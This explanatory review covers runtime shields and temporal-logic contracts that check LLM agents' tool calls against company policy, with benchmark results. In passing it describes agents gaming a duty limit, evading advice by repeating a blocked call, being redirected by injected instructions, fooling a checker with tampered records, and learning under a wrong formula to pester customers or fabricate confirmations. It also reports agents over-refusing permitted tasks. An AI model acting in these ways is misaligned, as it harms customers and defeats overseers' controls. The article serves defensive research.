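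The shield mainly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes, much as GRPO did in mathematics. On τ²-retail, it raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini passed in all five runs from 21% to 40%, but the share passed at least once rose only from 61% to 63%. The other 37% failed in all five runs even with the shield.

In *Sneaky Sasquatch*, GPT-5.4 mini failed 5% of the tasks every time without the shield and 14% with it. Five of the six models tested with this version of the shield failed the same share every time, 6 of 43 tasks (14%). Most likely these are largely the same tasks, and the shield itself, not just their difficulty, prevents the models from completing them.

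Translating the manuals into rules can go wrong at several points. Claude Opus 5 did the translation in a loop that checked the rules against test runs, which other model instances had labelled as compliant or not. Agreement with those labels is evidence that the rules are right, but not proof. When the smaller Claude Sonnet did the translation instead, the share of operations tasks that the small model Qwen3 passed in all three attempts fell from 64% to 34%.

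The labeler matters just as much. With GPT-4.1 as labeler, Qwen3 passed 80% of the *Sneaky Sasquatch* tasks in all three attempts. With any of five open-weight models without special training for the job, it passed at most 7%, far worse than with no shield. When a wrong label causes a rule to forbid the right action, the agent can't override it. With a 4-billion-parameter labeler fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels, Qwen3 passed 68%.

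After 25 calls in a MANTRA task, MENTOR lets the agent end the run even if a duty is still open. Without some limit, one wrongly recorded duty would keep the agent from ending the run until its 40 calls ran out. But the limit also means that an agent can avoid a real duty by continuing to make other calls until the limit is reached.

### When the agent ignores the advice

In one *Sneaky Sasquatch* task, Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium. The manual required it to check the inventory before giving any food. MENTOR blocked its attempt to hand over milk and named the exact call to make first. The agent tried other actions and proposed the milk again, but never checked the inventory. It broke no rule about giving food, but the patient went untreated.

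For models whose token probabilities are accessible, MENTOR has a stronger version that adjusts those probabilities as the model writes. It sets to zero the probability of tokens that can lead only to an unsafe tool name, and raises the probability of tokens that continue a progressing call. The increase grows the longer the agent delays that call. In the magnesium task, Llama could no longer write the premature call. It checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient. Across MANTRA's four domains, this version raised the share of tasks that Llama passed in all five runs from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

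But the token version did worse than written advice with Qwen3.6, the strongest open-weight model in the tests. Qwen3.6 passed 39% of the τ²-retail tasks in all five runs with written advice and 18% with the token version, slightly less than with no shield. A capable model seems to do better when it can read the reason and choose its own next step.

### Shields compared with training

For prohibitions and ordering rules about tool calls, a shield is clearly safer than training. In Yu's experiments, training with a rule checker still left violations in 10% of runs at best. A correct shield prevents all violations, provided that every call passes through it and the facts it relies on are true. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls runtime monitors such as Agent-C the most practical of the methods it reviews, but warns that their guarantees cover only one step or a short way ahead.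 Even if every action is safe, the agent may not do the task properly.

Shields are also easy to change. A company that lowers its refund limit only has to edit a formula, whereas changing a habit learned in training may require more training. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that customers often can't fine-tune the large commercial models at all. For MENTOR, translating the manuals took a $100-a-month subscription, and the labeler cost at most about 1.2 cents per task. Running the checks takes time, however, and Agent-C raised the average task duration with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

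Unforeseen situations are harder because Agent-C allows any call its rules don't forbid, including harmful ones. The opposite policy, refusing any call the rules don't allow, can block much of an agent's legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues tried this on a benchmark of attacks, with an agent that had permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A trained agent might recognize a harm that no rule covers, as the models in Chen's compaction tests did when they refused to disclose social security numbers, but nobody can predict which harms it will recognize.

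A shield can also acquire rules from experience. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) used a language model to study past runs in household tasks and Minecraft and write new LTL rules against the mistakes it found. Some of these rules were too strict, so the software dropped any rule that blocked the agent too often. This is reasonable for a rule against crafting a second wooden pickaxe, but an agent could remove a rule against unconfirmed refunds by repeatedly attempting them.

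These shields mostly fail to enforce rules about what an agent says. MENTOR isn't suitable for tasks that require talking to people, and when an agent discloses something in a chat message, there is no tool call to refuse. In the customer-service and travel tasks that Sankar and colleagues examined, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply succeeded 41% of the time without the shield and 30% with it.

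PolicyGuide partly addresses this by checking the conversation. Each time the customer writes, a language model uses a flowchart of the company's procedure to give the agent its next step. This suits τ²-bench's telecom domain, where an agent may have to guide a customer through several repairs without changing anything itself. PolicyGuide raised the share of telecom tasks that GPT-5.4 passed in all four attempts from 19% to 61%. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, giving the agent the flowchart alone raised the share from 25% to 33%, while the full method raised it to 68%. But PolicyGuide only advises the agent. It intercepts the first unauthorized change after each customer message, but the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it.

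Deadlines cause a similar problem. A shield can refuse a refund that comes too late, but it can't make the agent answer a customer within 30 minutes. MENTOR's reminders arrive with the results of tool calls, so an agent that spends those 30 minutes thinking doesn't get one before the deadline.

Training and shielding seem to belong together, because advice helps only an agent that can use it. SafePilot's results with robot plans support this, since the untrained model still failed most tasks even with feedback. An office agent could practice behind a shield, with GRPO reinforcing the attempts that respond well to a refusal. The trainer would have to subtract reward for each forbidden call the agent proposes, even though the shield stops it. Otherwise the agent would lose almost no reward by proposing one, and it may learn to rely on the shield instead of following the rules itself, which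 would be dangerous wherever the shield has a gap.

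## ContrAgent: checking a recorded run and writing the right rule

A shield acts while the agent is working. A company may also want to check finished runs, for example to audit last month's refunds or to score attempts in training. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses the same rules for live and finished runs. Two of its three authors, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent started from that company's open-source software.

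### Contracts and verdicts

ContrAgent writes each rule as a contract, which pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that the company's policy service returns valid refund limits, and the guarantee might be that the agent never refunds more than the limit. If the service returns an invalid limit and the agent refunds too much, the failure counts as the environment's fault under the contract.

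Both parts are LTLf formulas over yes-or-no facts about tool calls, results, permissions and running totals. Each part has its own automaton, but the software progresses the formula step by step during the run instead of building the automaton in full.

At any point in a run, a formula has one of four verdicts. It is currently satisfied or currently violated, depending on how it would come out if the run ended now, and the verdict becomes permanent once no continuation can change it. Take the rule "every refund request gets a response", G(request → F response), on a run that ends too soon:

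| Step | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | currently satisfied |
| 1 | refund request for order 1182 | currently violated |
| 2 | response about order 1182 | currently satisfied |
| 3 | refund request for order 1190 | currently violated |
| 4 | agent looks up order 1190 | currently violated |
| – | run ends | violated |

ContrAgent blocks a call only if it would make a verdict permanently bad, so it blocks nothing in this run. When the session ends, it lists the unanswered request and prompts the agent to respond. If the agent doesn't, the contract fails. MENTOR is stricter here because it doesn't let the agent finish.

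Xiao and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a check of the finished run finds a breach exactly when a live check would have found one. The assumption has to hold over the whole run, and every possible breach of the guarantee has to become permanent at some step, as an unconfirmed refund does.

The response rule doesn't meet the condition on breaches. The condition on assumptions matters when the environment fails late. Suppose the agent exceeds its refund limit at step 5, and the trace shows only at step 9 that the policy service was faulty. A live check at step 5 counts this as the agent's violation, but the final check doesn't.

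ContrAgent tests in advance whether all its contracts can be satisfied together, which exposes outright contradictions. It then checks each contract separately, so it can be slow to detect conflicts that arise during a run, such as when the agent still has to answer a complaint on a case it may no longer reply to.

### Results on four benchmarks

The live test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 SOPBench tasks in each of seven domains. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that ended without the forbidden action.

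| Setup | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

An agent with the rules in its prompt refused too often, especially under long procedures. With ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent using ContrAgent completed all of them. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

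The same contracts did worse on recorded runs. They caught 75% of the unsafe SOPBench runs from 23 models, and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover. SOPBench normally puts the rules in the agent's prompt, so the violations in its recorded runs may also be subtler than those of an agent that never saw the rules.

AgentDojo tests whether malicious instructions in tool results can redirect an agent. On recorded GPT-4o runs, ContrAgent cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A filter based on a language model let 6.8% of attacks succeed, with the same 71.8% of tasks completed, but it took about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent. ContrAgent's list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's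 reference solutions, which an office wouldn't have. A version with contracts mined from the attacks let only 0.8% succeed, but it was tested on those same attacks.

R-Judge tests whether a checker can identify which of 571 records of agent behavior are unsafe. ContrAgent's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for human judges. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent.

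On τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues scored 4,464 recorded runs against 37 policy rules. By the benchmark's own measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When they also required every attempt to be free of violations, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains. Nearly all the passing runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. More worryingly, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the telecom runs that passed.

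### What a trace has to record

In an October 2026 study, Kekatos and colleagues tested how much a temporal checker can do with the records that existing benchmarks provide. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which adds quantifiers such as "for every payee" to metric temporal logic. Each of their five general rules requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sharing data. They used MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, to check recorded runs against these rules, without running any agent.

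The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 runs in STAC, all of which end in a harmful action, and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. That false-alarm rate is far too high for a shield, but the rules might be useful for picking out runs for a person to review.

Temporal logic contributed little to these results. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains a recorded approval, and only 6 of the STAC runs do. A rule like "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, as a list of forbidden words would. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves payments, the rules flagged 79% of harmless runs.

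AgentDojo's runs can't contain approvals because the user sends only one message, before the agent starts work. In τ-bench the customer stays in the conversation, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a checker would catch.

History helps when the trace contains it. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags only payments to people who don't appear in earlier account records. False alarms on banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. The sample had only 25 harmless runs, though pooled runs from many models showed the same improvement.

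The checker also has to verify where a recorded fact came from. Tampering could make a version that accepted anything formatted like an account record pass 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only facts returned by a lookup the agent had made reduced this to zero, with no change in detection or false alarms. The two versions gave the same verdicts on runs without tampering, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the weakness.

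Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal checking depends as much on the record as on the logic. They propose twelve fields for every event, including the time, the object, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, and the state before and after. For a refund, the approval number would link the customer's "yes" to order 1182 only. In a companion paper on military planning, they have software between the agent and its tools write the record, so a misled agent can't falsify it. Agent-C's approval tool doesn't meet this requirement because the agent itself operates it.

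A complete record still needs correct labels. In the AgentDojo study, the labelling code initially treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, including unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Formulas that people misread

Even with a perfect trace, a check can give the wrong result if the formula doesn't mean what its author intended. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens. They began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before.

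When translating English into LTL, the students got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers 28%. Both groups made fewer errors translating LTL into English, about 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers. Many of the questions had caused disagreement in an earlier round, so these rates probably overstate errors on ordinary rules.

The most common mistake in writing rules was leaving out an "always". For example, the rule that nobody may cancel an order after it has closed is G(close → G ¬cancel). Without the inner G, it becomes G(close → ¬cancel), which forbids cancelling only in the same step as closing. If each step contains one tool call, no run can break this rule.

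Half of one group of students also read "until" as "weak until". Finite traces cause further difficulties, and Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* that even experts made mistakes about LTLf.

### Letting a language model translate

Language models can draft formulas quickly, as in MENTOR's translation of whole manuals, but their measured accuracy depends heavily on what the test includes. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) splits translation into three steps. The system first replaces phrases that name events with placeholders, so a sentence might become "prop_1 until prop_2". It then translates this sentence into LTL and matches each placeholder to an event the software can detect.

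With the placeholders already in place, a small specialized model translated every sentence in the three new datasets correctly. When the system had to do all the steps, accuracy dropped to between 46% and 60%. Most of the added errors came from matching phrases to events, for example recognizing that "drop off the long chair" means delivering a bench. An office has the same problem when a manual mentions "settled" cases and the database has states called "closed", "resolved" and "paid".

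Translating sentences from real documents into logic isn't a solved problem either. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. One of its formulas demanded an output as soon as a mode began, though the requirement did not. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of a specialized system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general model in that comparison, reached 15.4%. But these are old models, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found accuracy high enough to be useful in practice with a few examples in the prompt.

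A sentence's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to translate into temporal logic. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 formulas and found that they succeeded less often on formulas with larger automata and more deeply nested temporal operators. A long list of simple conditions may therefore be easier to translate correctly than a short rule about what must stay true until something else happens.

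A wrong formula gives no sign of being wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that a checker with a wrong formula can report no violations in an unsafe plan, and that no study has brought the rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. ContrAgent limits the matching problem by giving the language model a fixed vocabulary of events. It also translates each formula back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues used reviewed contracts in their experiments and left fully automatic translation to future work.

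### Asking about runs instead of formulas

People who can't write LTL can often say whether a particular run is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, November 2026) describes a learner that uses these judgments. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far. It then picks two formulas that classify some run differently, shows the user that run and asks whether it is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula.

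For the cancellation rule, the program could show the manager the run "close, look up order, cancel". The correct formula rejects this run and the one missing "always" accepts it, so a manager who says "that's not allowed" selects the correct formula without seeing either one. A run with one confirmation and two refunds would distinguish the two readings of the refund rule.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. With a hint that every pickup needs a delivery, the program found the formula after 16 labelled runs, including two at the start. Without the hint, it needed 20. Across 36 target rules, it always found a correct formula if it compared all the remaining candidates. It needed about 16 labelled runs on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 12 or 13 when it showed only runs that could occur in a given environment.

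The simulated user in these tests never makes a mistake, but a tired manager might approve a run one day and reject it the next, and one wrong label can permanently eliminate the right formula. When the program used wrong hints to exclude formulas, success fell to between 54% and 74%. The work required also grows quickly with the size of the rule. The largest rules tested had seven parts, while the formula for requiring a fresh confirmation before every refund has eleven, even counting each weak until as one part.

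### What a wrong formula teaches

Xiao and colleagues suggest turning contracts into reward machines for training, but they haven't tried this yet. If the formula were wrong, the training would teach the agent wrong habits.

Suppose a trainer writes the refund rule as ¬refund U confirm, using the ordinary "until" that many students misread. In four attempts at the same task, the customer initially decides against the refund. The table compares the attempts' scores and GRPO advantages under this formula and the correct one, ¬refund W confirm.

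| Attempt | Score, U | Advantage, U | Score, W | Advantage, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, hears "no" and stops | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Asks, hears "no" and offers an exchange | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Keeps asking until the customer gives in, then refunds | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Refunds without asking | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

Under the wrong formula, training reinforces only the attempt in which the agent pesters the customer into agreeing. It discourages accepting a refusal as strongly as issuing an unconfirmed refund. Worse, if the agent records confirmations itself, it could learn to record one that never happened. The correct formula has no rule against pestering, so it doesn't discourage it, but it doesn't favor pestering over stopping either.

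The harm from the faulty cancellation rule, G(close → ¬cancel), is harder to notice. Every run satisfies the rule, so every attempt scores 1 and every advantage is zero. An agent that cancels closed orders will keep doing so, and a test that uses the same formula will report perfect compliance. Logicians call a rule vacuous if a run can satisfy it without the behavior its author intended. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examines this problem in reinforcement learning guided by temporal logic.

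A trainer can catch both mistakes by testing the formula on a few labelled runs before training starts. These have to include bad runs, because the faulty cancellation rule accepts every good run. For the refund rule, the good runs should include one in which the customer says no and the agent stops, because ¬refund U confirm wrongly rejects it. English and colleagues supply one good run and one bad run for every sentence in their benchmark. The best system's formulas classified the good run correctly 71% to 80% of the time, but classified both runs correctly only 46% to 61% of the time.
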